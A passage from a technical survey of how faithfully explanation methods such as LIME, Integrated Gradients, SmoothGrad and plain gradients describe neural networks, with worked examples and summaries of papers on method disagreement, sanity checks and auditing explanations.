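| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 4 | 1 |
| LIME with masks, baseline (0, 0) | 4 | 1 |

At noise 1, multiplying by the input reverses the ranking, even though the copies and the fit are the same. Increasing the noise doesn't produce the LIME weights either. The slope for x1 peaks at 0.65 with noise of about 1.5, then falls because more copies land on the far sides of both corners, where x1 has no effect.

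Agarwal and colleagues prove an upper bound on how fast both explanations change as the input moves, and this bound gets lower as the noise widens. A user who wants a stronger guarantee of stability therefore has to accept a less local description of the network. In the paper's main experiments, the noise was about as wide as the spread of the data, so the explanations described a large part of the input space.

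### Masks and Integrated Gradients

With its masks restored, LIME has a closer relative in Integrated Gradients. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, derived what LIME's weights for image patches converge to as the number of copies grows. When the kernel is very wide, the weight of patch j is

βj = 2·(E[f | patch j present] − E[f])

where the averages run over the random masks. This is again the average change in output from switching the patch on.

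If the network is linear in the pixels, the weight is simpler and doesn't depend on the kernel at all. It is the sum, over the pixels of the patch, of

(pixel's weight in the network) × (pixel's value − replacement value)

Real networks aren't linear, so Garreau and Mardaoui replaced them with a linear approximation. They did not use the gradient at the image, because it may be saturated and because masked images are far from the original. Tan and colleagues measured this distance on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, as about 0.7 times the length of the image vector. Blacking out half the image should give roughly that distance, since √0.5 ≈ 0.71. LIME's kernel doesn't do much to reduce the influence of these distant images. By Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for the default settings, an image with half its patches missing still has a weight of 0.50.

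They therefore averaged the gradient along the straight line between the original image and the fully replaced one. Inserting this average into the linear formula gives the Integrated Gradients scores added up over the patch. This is an approximation, and they tested it on 1,000 images per network. They compared the five patches with the largest positive LIME weights to the five with the largest summed Integrated Gradients scores, using the number of shared patches divided by the number of distinct patches in the two lists:

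| Network | Layers | Overlap of the top five patches |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network, small images | 1 | 0.99 |
| VGG-style networks, small images | 4 | 0.81 |
| | 8 | 0.75 |
| | 12 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2, photographs | 88 | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121, photographs | 121 | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3, photographs | 159 | 0.35 |

Two lists of five patches that share three have an overlap of 0.43, while random lists would have an overlap of about 0.05. The two methods are clearly related, but on the networks closest to practical use they disagree about two or more of the five patches. Garreau and Mardaoui report that the two methods' weights are quite different even when the top patches match. The agreement is almost perfect only for the one-layer network, which classified just 35% of its images correctly.

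Garreau and Mardaoui's condition for agreement is that the network is smooth enough. More specifically, the two methods agree when the output is a sum of separate terms, one for each patch, where each term can be arbitrarily nonlinear but has no jumps. Switching a patch on then always changes the output by the change in that patch's term, so that change is its LIME weight. By completeness, the Integrated Gradients scores of the patch's pixels add up to the same change. This is why both methods give (4, 1) for the logit of the example network, despite the saturation.

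The two methods stop agreeing when features interact. If the output being explained is the probability, the sigmoid makes each feature's effect depend on the other feature. Integrated Gradients then gives attributions of (0.43, 0.06), while LIME, with all masks weighted equally, gives (0.37, 0.12). Deep image classifiers presumably combine patches extensively, which would explain the falling overlap, but the experiment didn't measure interactions.

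The two explanations can be unrelated when the model's output jumps. Garreau and Mardaoui analyse a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of some shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape extends over p patches and removed patches are replaced with black, LIME gives each of these patches a weight of about 1/2^(p−1) when the kernel is wide. Integrated Gradients gives them all zero, because the detector's gradient is zero wherever it exists.

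Both methods must also use the same baseline. By default, LIME replaces a patch with its average colour, while Integrated Gradients usually uses a black baseline. If a linear network gives the same weight to every pixel in a patch, replacing the patch with its average colour doesn't change the output, because the sum of the pixel values stays the same. LIME therefore gives the patch a weight of zero, even if the patch is bright and its brightness strongly affects the output.

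### Eight methods as linear approximations

These results are special cases of a framework in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* by Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022). An explanation in this framework is the linear model g that minimises the average of some loss over a chosen neighbourhood of the input:

g* = the g with the smallest E[loss(f, g)] over altered copies of x

The loss must be zero only when f and g agree on every copy, except perhaps for a constant. It can compare either the outputs of f and g or their slopes. Eight methods fit this description (one of them, occlusion, removes one feature at a time and records the drop in output):

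| Method | Altered copies | The linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise added | outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise added | slopes |
| Gradient | Gaussian noise added, width approaching 0 | slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | input multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 | slopes |
| Gradient × input | input multiplied by a factor approaching 1 | slopes |
| LIME | features removed, with LIME's kernel | outputs |
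| KernelSHAP | features removed, with the Shapley kernel | outputs |
| Occlusion | one feature removed | change in output |

SmoothGrad matches the linear surrogate because the vector closest to a set of gradients, in squared distance, is their average. The match is exact for any number of noisy copies of the input, while C-LIME gives the same result only in the limit of infinitely many copies. For Integrated Gradients, the surrogate's slopes are with respect to the factor that scales each feature, so the chain rule multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value.

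The framework doesn't cover all saliency maps. Han and colleagues exclude Grad-CAM and the maps of absolute gradients that are common for photographs. Absolute gradients can't reproduce a model with negative weights, so they don't approximate the network in the framework's sense.

### No free lunch

Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem that an explanation accurate in one neighbourhood is inaccurate in some other one, unless the network is linear. Let D be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all inputs. Every explanation has an error of at least D at some input, because no linear model has a smaller worst-case error. A neighbourhood that stretches from the original input to that point contains this error.

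No linear model can approximate the example network's logit with an error below 1 on every input where both features lie between 0 and 2. The tangent plane at (2, 1) is 4 + x2, which is exact wherever x1 is at least 1 but wrong by 4 where x1 is 0. LIME's surrogate, written in the original features, is 2·x1 + x2. It is exact on all four masked inputs but wrong by 2 at (1, 1), where it gives 3 instead of 5.

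The theorem is less discouraging than its name suggests, because the neighbourhood where an explanation does poorly may consist of inputs that nobody would ever encounter, and the proof does not establish how common such neighbourhoods are. In practice, it makes sense to ask for the best explanation only after specifying the neighbourhood.

To help with this choice, Han and colleagues propose a test called *model recovery*: if the network happens to be linear, the explanation should return its weights. The gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass on continuous features. Integrated Gradients, gradient × input, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. For the income of the lender's applicant, they give 3 instead of 0.5. The resulting advice depends on the data:

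- For continuous features, use a method based on added noise, or Integrated Gradients without the final multiplication by the input.
- For features that are either present or absent, use LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion.
- For features with several separate values, design a new method, because none of the eight is suitable.

Apart from the issue of scale, Han and colleagues also object to masks on continuous features because a mask tests only two values of each feature. If a model computes sin(x) and the input is π, removing the feature by setting it to 0 leaves the output at 0, so LIME finds no effect.

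That objection is sound, but model recovery is a weaker basis for choosing because it counts sensitivity as correct and contribution as wrong, although they measure different things. An applicant who asks how much her income helped her wants its contribution, 3, rather than the model's sensitivity to it, 0.5. Noise-based methods can also miss an input's effect, as the zero gradient for x1 in the example network shows.

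The experiments support the framework. Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions of a small neural network that estimates life expectancy from 20 features of a country. SmoothGrad and the gradient gave similar explanations, while LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input formed another group. On these data, the methods divided mainly by whether they measure sensitivities or contributions, rather than by whether they use gradients or fit a surrogate.

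The researchers then altered the features that each explanation ranked lowest, which should barely affect the prediction if the ranking is right. The contribution methods did best when they set those features to zero, while SmoothGrad and the gradient did best when they added noise instead. This kind of test therefore favours methods whose neighbourhood resembles the alterations used in the test.

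### How often do the methods disagree?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use methods such as LIME, SHAP and gradients at work. Twenty-two almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They typically look at the top five to ten features and count it as a disagreement when the explanations differ in which features are at the top, in their order or in their signs. All but one thought the importance values themselves can't be compared across methods.

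Krishna and colleagues used these answers to build six measures of agreement. The simplest, *feature agreement*, is the share of features that two top-k lists have in common. In the example network, the gradient ranks x2 first and LIME ranks x1 first, so feature agreement is 0 for k = 1. For k = 2 it is 1, because both lists contain both features. *Rank agreement* counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, so it is still 0 for k = 2.

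Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to six explanation methods, four datasets and eight models, and found frequent disagreement across kinds of model and data. Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as a median rank correlation below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, the data scientists either resolved the conflict with an arbitrary rule, such as relying on a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve it.

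Explanations with a low correlation can all be correct. Two correct explanations can even give the same feature opposite signs. In the lender's formula, the sensitivity to missed payments is −2 for everyone, but an applicant with no missed payments gets a contribution of +1 relative to the average applicant. One of the interviewed data scientists had seen "bankruptcy" count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another, and called this a clear disagreement. Sarpong and Commey consider it ill-posed in most such cases to ask which explanation is correct, because the methods define importance differently. On this view, a conflict suggests a fault only if both methods use the same output, baseline and kind of alteration.

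Some disagreement is just sampling noise. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, a 2026 paper, measured how much SHAP and LIME explanations change when an analyst sorts numerical features into bins. With five or more bins, LIME's explanations changed no more than they do between repeated runs on the same input. With three bins of equal width, SHAP's explanations shifted by about 5% of the total credit, enough to reorder features in the middle of the ranking but not the top three. Because LIME's explanations vary between runs, it is worth running it more than once before treating a difference between LIME and a gradient as meaningful.

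Another response is to change the network. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, a 2023 paper, adds agreement between explanation methods to the training objective, so developers can control how much the explanations conflict. Only people who train the network themselves can do this, and it makes agreement a poor test of faithfulness, because the network was trained to produce it.

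## Is the gradient faithful to the network?

The gradient is arguably faithful to the network because it is computed from the network's own weights at the input being explained, without a second model. The argument is stronger for ReLU networks, because a ReLU network is exactly linear in some region around almost every input.

### Exact inside a region

As long as no ReLU switches between passing on its input and outputting zero, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so it behaves as a linear model. The creases of the example network divide its inputs into six regions, and the logit has a simple formula in each:

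| | x2 below 0 | x2 above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 below 0 | 0 | x2 |
| x1 between 0 and 1 | 4·x1 | 4·x1 + x2 |
| x1 above 1 | 4 | 4 + x2 |

The input (2, 1) lies in the bottom right region, 1 unit from the nearest crease. For any step shorter than that, the gradient (0, 1) gives the exact change in the logit.

But gradient × input adds up to 1, while the logit is 5. The missing 4 is the constant in the formula 4 + x2, which comes from the −1 inside the second ReLU, a constant called a *bias*. Arcadia Science (2025), a biotechnology company, points out that in a simple ReLU network without biases, multiplying the gradient by the input reproduces the output exactly. Doubling every feature in such a network doubles every hidden value and therefore the output, so the output can't level off on the way from zero to the input. The slopes also stay the same along the way, so gradient × input is identical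 to Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero.

Scores can add up exactly to the output and still miss a feature that matters. One example is a model that outputs the smaller of two positive features, which a network without biases can compute as ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 − x2). At (1, 3), the scores add up to the output, 1, but x2 gets a score of zero, even though setting x2 to zero would lower the output to 0.

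### An exact linear form for language models

Most language models are transformers, which don't have linear regions. A transformer represents each token by an embedding vector and mixes these vectors through *attention*, which averages them with weights that depend on the text. It also rescales the vectors and often uses smooth curves in place of ReLUs. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) showed that many such models still have an exact linear form at any single input.

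Each operation in these models multiplies its input by something that itself depends on the input. Golden freezes this multiplier at the value it has for the text in question and lets only the rest vary. One such operation is Swish, a smooth relative of the ReLU:

Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(x)

At x = 2, the sigmoid is 0.881 and Swish is 1.762. The frozen slope is 0.881, and 0.881 × 2 gives back 1.762 exactly. The ordinary derivative is 1.091, and 1.091 × 2 = 2.182 is too high. But the ordinary derivative predicts changes better. If x goes from 2 to 2.1, Swish rises by 0.109. The ordinary derivative predicts 0.109 and the frozen slope predicts 0.088.

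For a whole model, the method produces one matrix per token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results should give the vector from which the model predicts the next token. Golden calls the set of matrices the "detached Jacobian" (a Jacobian is a table of gradients, one for each number in the output). The relative error of this reconstruction was about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic. Golden applied the method to models as large as a compressed Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Golden's later version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports an error below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic for models up to Qwen 3 14B. The reconstruction from the ordinary Jacobian was far from the true output.

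These errors are no larger than expected from rounding, so the claim of exactness is sound. Exactness is also easier to achieve than it sounds. For any function f and any nonzero number x, f(x) = [f(x)/x] · x, which is a linear form that is exact at x but reveals nothing new about f. Golden's matrices are more meaningful because they come from the model's own operations, but they depend on which parts the analyst freezes. Llama's version of Swish multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and the 2025 paper freezes one of them. If the two are 2 and 3, freezing the first credits the whole product of 6 to the second, and freezing the second credits it all to the first. Both choices reconstruct the output exactly. Ordinary gradient × input credits 6 to each, which is why it overshoots. Golden also freezes the attention weights, so a word that matters only because it directs attention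 to another word gets no credit.

The matrices are also far too large to read. In Llama 3.2 3B, each one is 3,072 by 3,072, or about 9.4 million entries. Golden extracts the few directions that dominate each matrix and looks up the nearest words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the input directions matched words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and the output directions matched plausible next words such as "most" and "first". In a pilot test, Golden computed a matrix for the phrase "The Golden Gate" and mixed its output into the processing of unrelated prompts. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. This is evidence that the matrices contain meaningful information, though the paper gives only one example for each of three models. Steering a model also doesn't test whether the matrices attribute its output to individual words correctly.

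Golden acknowledges that the linear form holds only at the given input, and that the matrices would be extremely different a short distance away. Golden thinks this matters less for language, because real inputs are always words, never points between them. But people often want to know what would happen if a word were different. The linear form can't be used to predict this, because swapping a word also changes the parts that were frozen.

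### When the slope changes too fast

ReLU networks don't have this problem inside a linear region, but the region may be very small. Each ReLU can add a crease, and large networks have many ReLUs. Suppose we add a tiny zigzag to the example network's logit. The zigzag depends on x2, rises and falls with a slope of 3, and has a height of 0.01. Each tooth takes only a few extra ReLUs. The predictions stay practically the same because the zigzag is so small, but the slope for x2, which used to be 1, now switches between 4 and −2 every 0.0033 units of x2.

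The gradient of this network is still exact, but it is of little use for predicting the effect of a visible change. Raising x2 from 1 to 1.5 raises the logit by about 0.5, but the gradient predicts a rise of 2 or a fall of 1, depending on which side of a tooth the input is on. SmoothGrad with noise of width 0.1 averages over many teeth and recovers the slope of 1 almost exactly.

It isn't obvious whether the speckle in real saliency maps is a nuisance like the zigzag or something the network relies on. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that it reflects how the network really works. They measure speckle by splitting a saliency map into waves, from broad bands to pixel-sized flicker, and taking the average frequency weighted by strength. They then trained networks that differed only in how sharply their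 ReLUs bend, using the smooth curve

SoftPlus(x) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βx))

which approaches a ReLU as β grows. On Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two sizes of Imagenette (three collections of small or medium-sized images), the average frequency rose with β. They repeated the experiment with ten random starting points per dataset.

The speckle therefore comes at least partly from sharp corners in the network. This supports the gradient's faithfulness, since a network with abrupt transitions should have an abrupt gradient. But a bright speck may not mark a pixel that the decision depends on, because the zigzag also produces real slopes without affecting any decision.

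### The gap that smoothing opens

If the speckle belongs to the network, a method that smooths it away is in effect explaining a different, smoother network. Mehrpanah and colleagues define the *explanation gap* as the squared difference between the gradients of the two, added up over the data:

gap = ∫ |∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)|² dx

where f is the original network and f̃ is the smoother one. The raw gradient involves no second network, so its gap is zero by definition. For other methods nobody can usually write down f̃, so Mehrpanah and colleagues substitute the change in average frequency that the method causes. The table gives the average frequency of each method's maps, with this estimate of the gap in brackets. The units are arbitrary, and each figure is an average over 1,000 images:

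| Method | Small network with ReLUs | Same design with smoothed ReLUs | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.390 (0) | 0.202 (0) | 0.263 (0) | 0.222 (0) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 (0.104) | 0.196 (0.005) | 0.247 (0.017) | 0.221 (0.001) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 (0.007) | 0.205 (0.003) | 0.253 (0.010) | 0.221 (0.001) |

On the small ReLU network, SmoothGrad reduces the average frequency by about a quarter. Replacing the ReLUs before training nearly halves it, and the resulting maps have no gap because they are plain gradients of the network in use. This makes a smoother network attractive to a developer who can train one, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing network. Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at a preset accuracy for each dataset to make the networks comparable, and note that ReLU networks usually reach it faster. On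 the vision transformer, SmoothGrad hardly changes the frequency. Grad-CAM has the largest gaps on the two standard networks, at 0.130 and 0.041.

A serious weakness of the estimate is that it ignores position. If a saliency map were shifted sideways, its frequencies would stay the same and the estimated gap would be zero, even though the map would highlight the wrong pixels. Mehrpanah and colleagues consider this insensitivity an advantage. The small figures for Integrated Gradients therefore show that its maps are about as speckled as the gradient's, but not that the two agree on which pixels matter.

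We also can't use the definition to test whether the gradient is faithful, because it takes the gradient as the standard. In the zigzag example, SmoothGrad differs from the gradient by 3 at almost every input, yet it correctly predicts the effect of any step larger than a few teeth. This difference is SmoothGrad's error if the user wants the slope at one exact point, and the raw gradient's error if the user wants the average slope nearby.

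### What a gradient reveals to someone who can't see the network

A rejected loan applicant has only her score and the list of numbers the lender sends her as an explanation. She doesn't have the lender's network, so she can't compute its gradient at nearby inputs. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines how much such a list can add to what she already knows.

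They start from the set of all models that the lender might be using, given what the applicant knows. Her score rules out every model that would have given her a different one. The explanation also rules out every model that gives the same score but a different explanation. They call the explanation *informative* if the remaining models are, as a group, less flexible than before.

The *Rademacher complexity* measures how flexible a group of models is. To calculate it, we draw n random inputs and label each +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. We score each model by the average of label times output, take the highest score in the group, and average that over many draws. For models with outputs between −1 and 1, a group that can match any labels has a complexity of 1, and a rigid group has a complexity close to 0.

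This definition identifies explanations that are faithful but useless. If the lender "explains" a score of 2 by repeating that the score is 2, the explanation agrees perfectly with the model but rules nothing out.

A gradient can reveal enough to reconstruct the whole model. Suppose the applicant, who has an income of 6 and one missed payment, knows that the lender's model is linear, that her score is 2 and that the gradient is (0.5, −2). The constant must be 2 − 0.5·6 + 2·1 = 1, so she has the lender's formula and can calculate anyone's score.

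If the applicant knows only that the model is differentiable and its outputs lie between −1 and 1, the gradient is not informative. The proof takes any model that matches the random labels as well as possible and changes it in a tiny neighbourhood of her file so that its gradient there equals the one she received. The neighbourhood can be small enough to contain none of the random inputs, so the model still matches the labels equally well. The complexity of this set of models is 1 both with and without the gradient. The gradient is also uninformative if the model is a polynomial of unknown degree, or a linear model plus small, steep wiggles like the zigzag.

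Günther and colleagues give several conditions under which the gradient becomes informative:

- The model is linear, with a known limit on its coefficients.
- The model is a polynomial with known limits on its degree and coefficients.
- There are known limits on how steep the model can be and on how fast its slopes can change. (A limit on steepness alone isn't enough.)
- The steepness has a known limit, and the lender supplies two more numbers with the gradient, a radius r and a rate δ, and guarantees that within r of the applicant's file the slopes change by no more than δ per unit of distance.

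The last condition is the most practical. It implies that the gradient's prediction for a step of length t within the radius r is off by at most δt²/2. If δ is 0.1 and r is at least 1, a second missed payment would lower the applicant's score by between 1.95 and 2.05 points. For the example network at (2, 1), a developer could truthfully guarantee δ = 0 within any radius below 1.

The gradient is exact at a point, but the theorem shows that it gives no information about the model at any other point unless something else limits how fast the model can change. How worrying this is depends on what the user can assume. The set of all differentiable functions includes models that no training procedure would produce, and a trained network is surely less erratic than those. But users rarely have a proven limit on its curvature, and the rapid changes in image gradients are a reason not to assume that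 the curvature is low. Under the definition, any reduction in complexity also counts as informative, however small, so an "informative" gradient could still be nearly worthless.

Günther and colleagues restrict their analysis to tabular data and leave images for later work. They prove similar results for SHAP on deep decision trees, so they attribute the problem to explaining complicated models one input at a time rather than to gradients. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions, and Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that local explanations in their current form would be adequate.

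### Checking explanations from outside

A guarantee holds only if the lender is honest, and a lender could also invent the gradient. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies whether outsiders could detect this. The auditor, who might be a regulator or a group of applicants pooling their letters, sees a random sample of cases with the decision and explanation for each, but can't inspect the model or submit new cases.

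In this framework, each explanation consists of a region around one case and a simple classifier that should agree with the model there. The auditor wants to estimate how many explanations disagree with the model on more than a chosen share of their region. To check one explanation, the auditor needs other cases that fall within its region. The number of cases needed therefore depends on the *locality* λ, the probability that a random case falls within the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the auditor may need a number of cases roughly proportional to 1/λ, and that a number of this order is enough.

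The regions can be very small when there are many features. In one of their examples, the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, with one class on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer spheres. A linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere either misclassifies at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion, so a region that small would probably contain none of a lender's other applicants.

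The spheres are an artificial example, and the lower bound concerns the worst case. It guarantees only that for any auditor, some model and some explainer will fool it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that the regions are tiny in practice too, because a SmoothGrad map of one photograph would be useless for classifying almost any other photograph. That is plausible, but they don't measure the regions. Gradient explanations also don't usually come with a stated region, so the framework has to supply one. The same argument applies to LIME.

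The result depends heavily on the restriction to random cases. An auditor who could submit altered applications and see the scores could check a reported gradient by changing one feature at a time. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg recommend giving an independent auditor more access to the model. They show that customers cannot establish that their explanations are faithful just by comparing the information they received.

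### Same probabilities, different logit gradients

All of this assumes that the gradient describes the right output. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that for the usual choice, the logit of one class, this is doubtful. Suppose a classifier has logits z1, z2 and so on, and we add the same function g(x) to all of them. The softmax then gives

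e^(z1 + g) / (e^(z1 + g) + e^(z2 + g) + …) = e^z1 / (e^z1 + e^z2 + …)

because the factor e^g cancels. Every probability stays the same at every input, and so does every decision. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g, and g can be anything.

We can turn the example network into a two-class classifier by giving the second class a constant logit of 0. At (2, 1) the logits are 5 and 0, the first class has a probability of 0.993, and the gradient of its logit is (0, 1). If we add g = 3·x1 to both logits, they become 11 and 6. The probability is still 0.993, but the gradient is now (3, 1), so x1 appears to be more influential than x2. With g = −x2 the gradient would be (0, 0), and neither feature would seem to matter.

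Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". A logit is a real quantity in the network, and its gradient describes it correctly. But people who ask why the network chose "husky" want to know about the choice, and the "husky" logit can be shifted freely without affecting any choice, as long as the other logits shift by the same amount.

The better reply is to explain an output that doesn't depend on g. Probabilities and the training loss don't, as Srinivas and Fleuret point out, and neither do the log-odds of a class. The difference between two logits doesn't either, because g cancels in the subtraction. In the example, the gradient of z1 − z2 is (0, 1) whatever g is. A binary classifier with a single logit and a sigmoid avoids the problem because its logit is the log-odds, which the probability determines completely.

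Of these alternatives, logit differences and log-odds are the most useful because their gradients don't shrink toward zero for confident predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that the gradient of the loss does, so small accidental effects of training can easily outweigh it. The argument also applies to linear surrogates. A surrogate fitted to one class's logit would change with g, while one fitted to the probability would not.

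Srinivas and Fleuret add a second manipulation that no choice of output can prevent. As with the zigzag, adding a high-frequency, low-amplitude sine wave to the loss barely changes its value but can change its gradient by any amount. Unlike in the softmax argument, the network's outputs do change slightly, and the gradient correctly reflects the change.

If training doesn't determine the logit gradients, it is puzzling that they often highlight sensible parts of an image. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit also roughly measures how typical an image is of its class. The gradient of the husky logit would then point towards a more typical husky, which isn't the same as what separates a husky from a wolf. To test the idea, they trained four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. One was trained normally, one with a method meant to improve this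 measure of typicality, one with a method meant to worsen it, and one with a penalty on large gradients. They then replaced the pixels that the gradient ranked lowest and measured how much accuracy remained. The versions trained to improve the measure or to have smaller gradients kept the most accuracy, and the version trained to worsen the measure kept the least.

In another experiment, they used the gradients of all four networks to choose which pixels to replace in the ordinary network's input. The gradients of the improved and penalised networks identified the pixels unimportant to that network better than its own gradient did. A network's own gradient gives its exact slopes, but another network's gradient can evidently be a better guide to how it responds to large changes in the input.

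Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients or to use them only with networks trained in one of these two ways. For classifiers with a softmax, their argument is a good reason to avoid the plain logit but not to give up gradients, since a difference of logits is just as easy to compute.

### Randomising the weights

An older, much less demanding test checks whether a saliency map depends on the trained weights. An edge detector can draw a convincing outline of a dog without using a network, so a saliency map that looks right may have nothing to do with what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed replacing the trained weights with random ones and computing the map again. The paper randomised the whole network at once, layer by layer in sequence, or a single layer at a time. If the map hardly changes, it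 can't be explaining what the network learned in training.

The plain gradient passed the randomisation test, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation discards negative values on the backward pass, which makes the maps cleaner, and Guided Grad-CAM combines it with Grad-CAM. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test and found that randomisation changes the maps of every method that leaves the backward pass unmodified. The rank correlation between the old and new maps fell almost to zero as soon as the last layer was randomised.

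Passing this test is only a weak recommendation for the gradient. The weights appear directly in its formula, so it would be unlikely to stay the same when they change. A method that produced worthless maps by shuffling the pixels according to the weights would also pass.

Failing the test is also less conclusive than it seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images. In a photograph of a single object, the object's outline and the evidence for its class largely overlap, so a map can look similar before and after randomisation. The paper therefore used images containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, with one network trained to recognise the shape and another to recognise the digit. On these images, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly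 different maps for a random network, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method.

Researchers still use the test as a minimum requirement for new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, a 2025 paper on a more interpretable image classifier, randomises the classifier's layers one after another, starting with the deepest, and reports how far the correlation with the original maps falls.

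## Is the linear surrogate faithful to the network?

A linear surrogate's weights describe the network only to the extent that the surrogate reproduces the network's outputs, and the fitting procedure doesn't guarantee that it does. LIME's original recall test didn't include any neural networks, so it couldn't show how serious this problem is for them.

### Measuring the fit

The usual measure of local fit is R², which compares the surrogate's errors with the variation in the network's own outputs:

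R² = 1 − Σ π(z)·[f(z) − g(z′)]² / Σ π(z)·[f(z) − f̄]²

Here f is the network, g the surrogate and π the weight of a copy, as in LIME's formula, and f̄ is the weighted average of the network's outputs. According to Gaudel and colleagues, 1 means a perfect fit, 0 means the surrogate does no better than predicting the same number for every copy, and a negative value means it does worse.

R² is low when the effect of one patch depends heavily on which other patches are present. For example, a network might output 1 if exactly one of two patches is visible and 0 otherwise. Switching on the first patch raises the output by 1 if the second is missing and lowers it by 1 if the second is present. With all four masks weighted equally, the surrogate's weights for both patches are zero, and so is R². The zeros are correct averages, but they don't mean that the patches are irrelevant, because switching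 either patch on or off changes the output for every masked copy.

A high R² can mislead too, because it measures fit only on masked copies of the input. For the logit of the example network at (2, 1), the weights are (4, 1) and R² is exactly 1. A user who reduces x1 by 10%, from 2 to 1.8, might expect the logit to fall by 0.4, but it doesn't fall.

### Fit from image to image

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, measured the surrogate's fit for every image they explained. They used human ratings of 1,367 AI-generated pictures to train a small add-on for each of six pretrained image networks, which predicts how authentic a picture looks to people. They trained ten versions of each add-on. For LIME, they divided each picture into at most 150 patches and made 1,200 masked copies, keeping each patch with a probability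 of 0.7.

| Network | Average R² | Lowest and highest R² |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.60 | 0.29 to 0.82 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.30 to 0.79 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.54 | 0.24 to 0.82 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.48 | 0.27 to 0.77 |
| ResNet152 | 0.44 | 0.21 to 0.79 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.44 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

On three of the six networks, the surrogate accounts for less than half of the variation on average. Scores vary widely within each network, so the average for ResNet152 is a poor guide to the fit on any one picture. The scores may also slightly overstate the fit. A linear model with 150 weights, fitted to 1,200 random numbers, would reach an R² of about one eighth by chance if scored on those same numbers. These networks predict a rating and have no softmax, so flattened probabilities can't explain the poor fit.

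The LIME maps were nevertheless fairly stable, with average correlations between the ten versions of one network ranging from 0.76 to 0.88. But a repeatable map isn't evidence of a good fit, because the best linear approximation can be much the same every time and still miss half of what the network does.

Re Depaolini and Hasson also averaged the predictions of all 60 models, and the average predicted the ratings better than any single model. They could explain this combined predictor by masking small squares one at a time and recording the drop in the rating, but this took several hours per picture. LIME would have been much faster. Its surrogates fit fairly well, with an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7, but their maps had a correlation of only about 0.5 to 0.6 with the directly measured ones, so they rejected LIME for this purpose. The comparison is a little harsh on LIME because the two methods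 mask the picture differently. The direct method blacks out one square at a time, while LIME removes about 30% of the patches together and fills them with the picture's average colour, so even a perfect surrogate would have produced a somewhat different map.

The software can easily report R² with each explanation because it has already computed the numbers needed to calculate it. Users can then discard a surrogate that fits badly.

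### Runs that disagree

Tan and colleagues measured how much LIME's random masks change its explanations from run to run, using 100 ImageNet photographs. They ran LIME with ten random seeds per photograph and compared the 20 highest-ranked patches between runs. They calculated the overlap between two lists as the number of shared patches divided by the number of distinct patches in the two lists combined. At the kernel width they give as the default, 0.25, the overlap was only about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 masked copies, which means two lists shared about 11 of their 20 patches. Two random lists from an image with 50 patches would share 8 on average. On one photograph, the overlap was still below 0.4 with 16,384 copies.

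Tan and colleagues attribute the surrogate's poor fit to the kernel. In their formula, a copy's weight is e^(−m/σ²), where m is the number of missing patches, and with σ = 0.25 almost every copy has a negligible weight. The ridge penalty, which pulls the surrogate's coefficients towards zero, then outweighs the data. As a result, the surrogate is nearly constant, its R² is close to zero, and the ranking is random.

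However, Garreau and Mardaoui describe a different default for images. Their kernel has the same width of 0.25 but uses the cosine distance between masks, which makes an enormous difference. With 20 patches, the two formulas give these weights:

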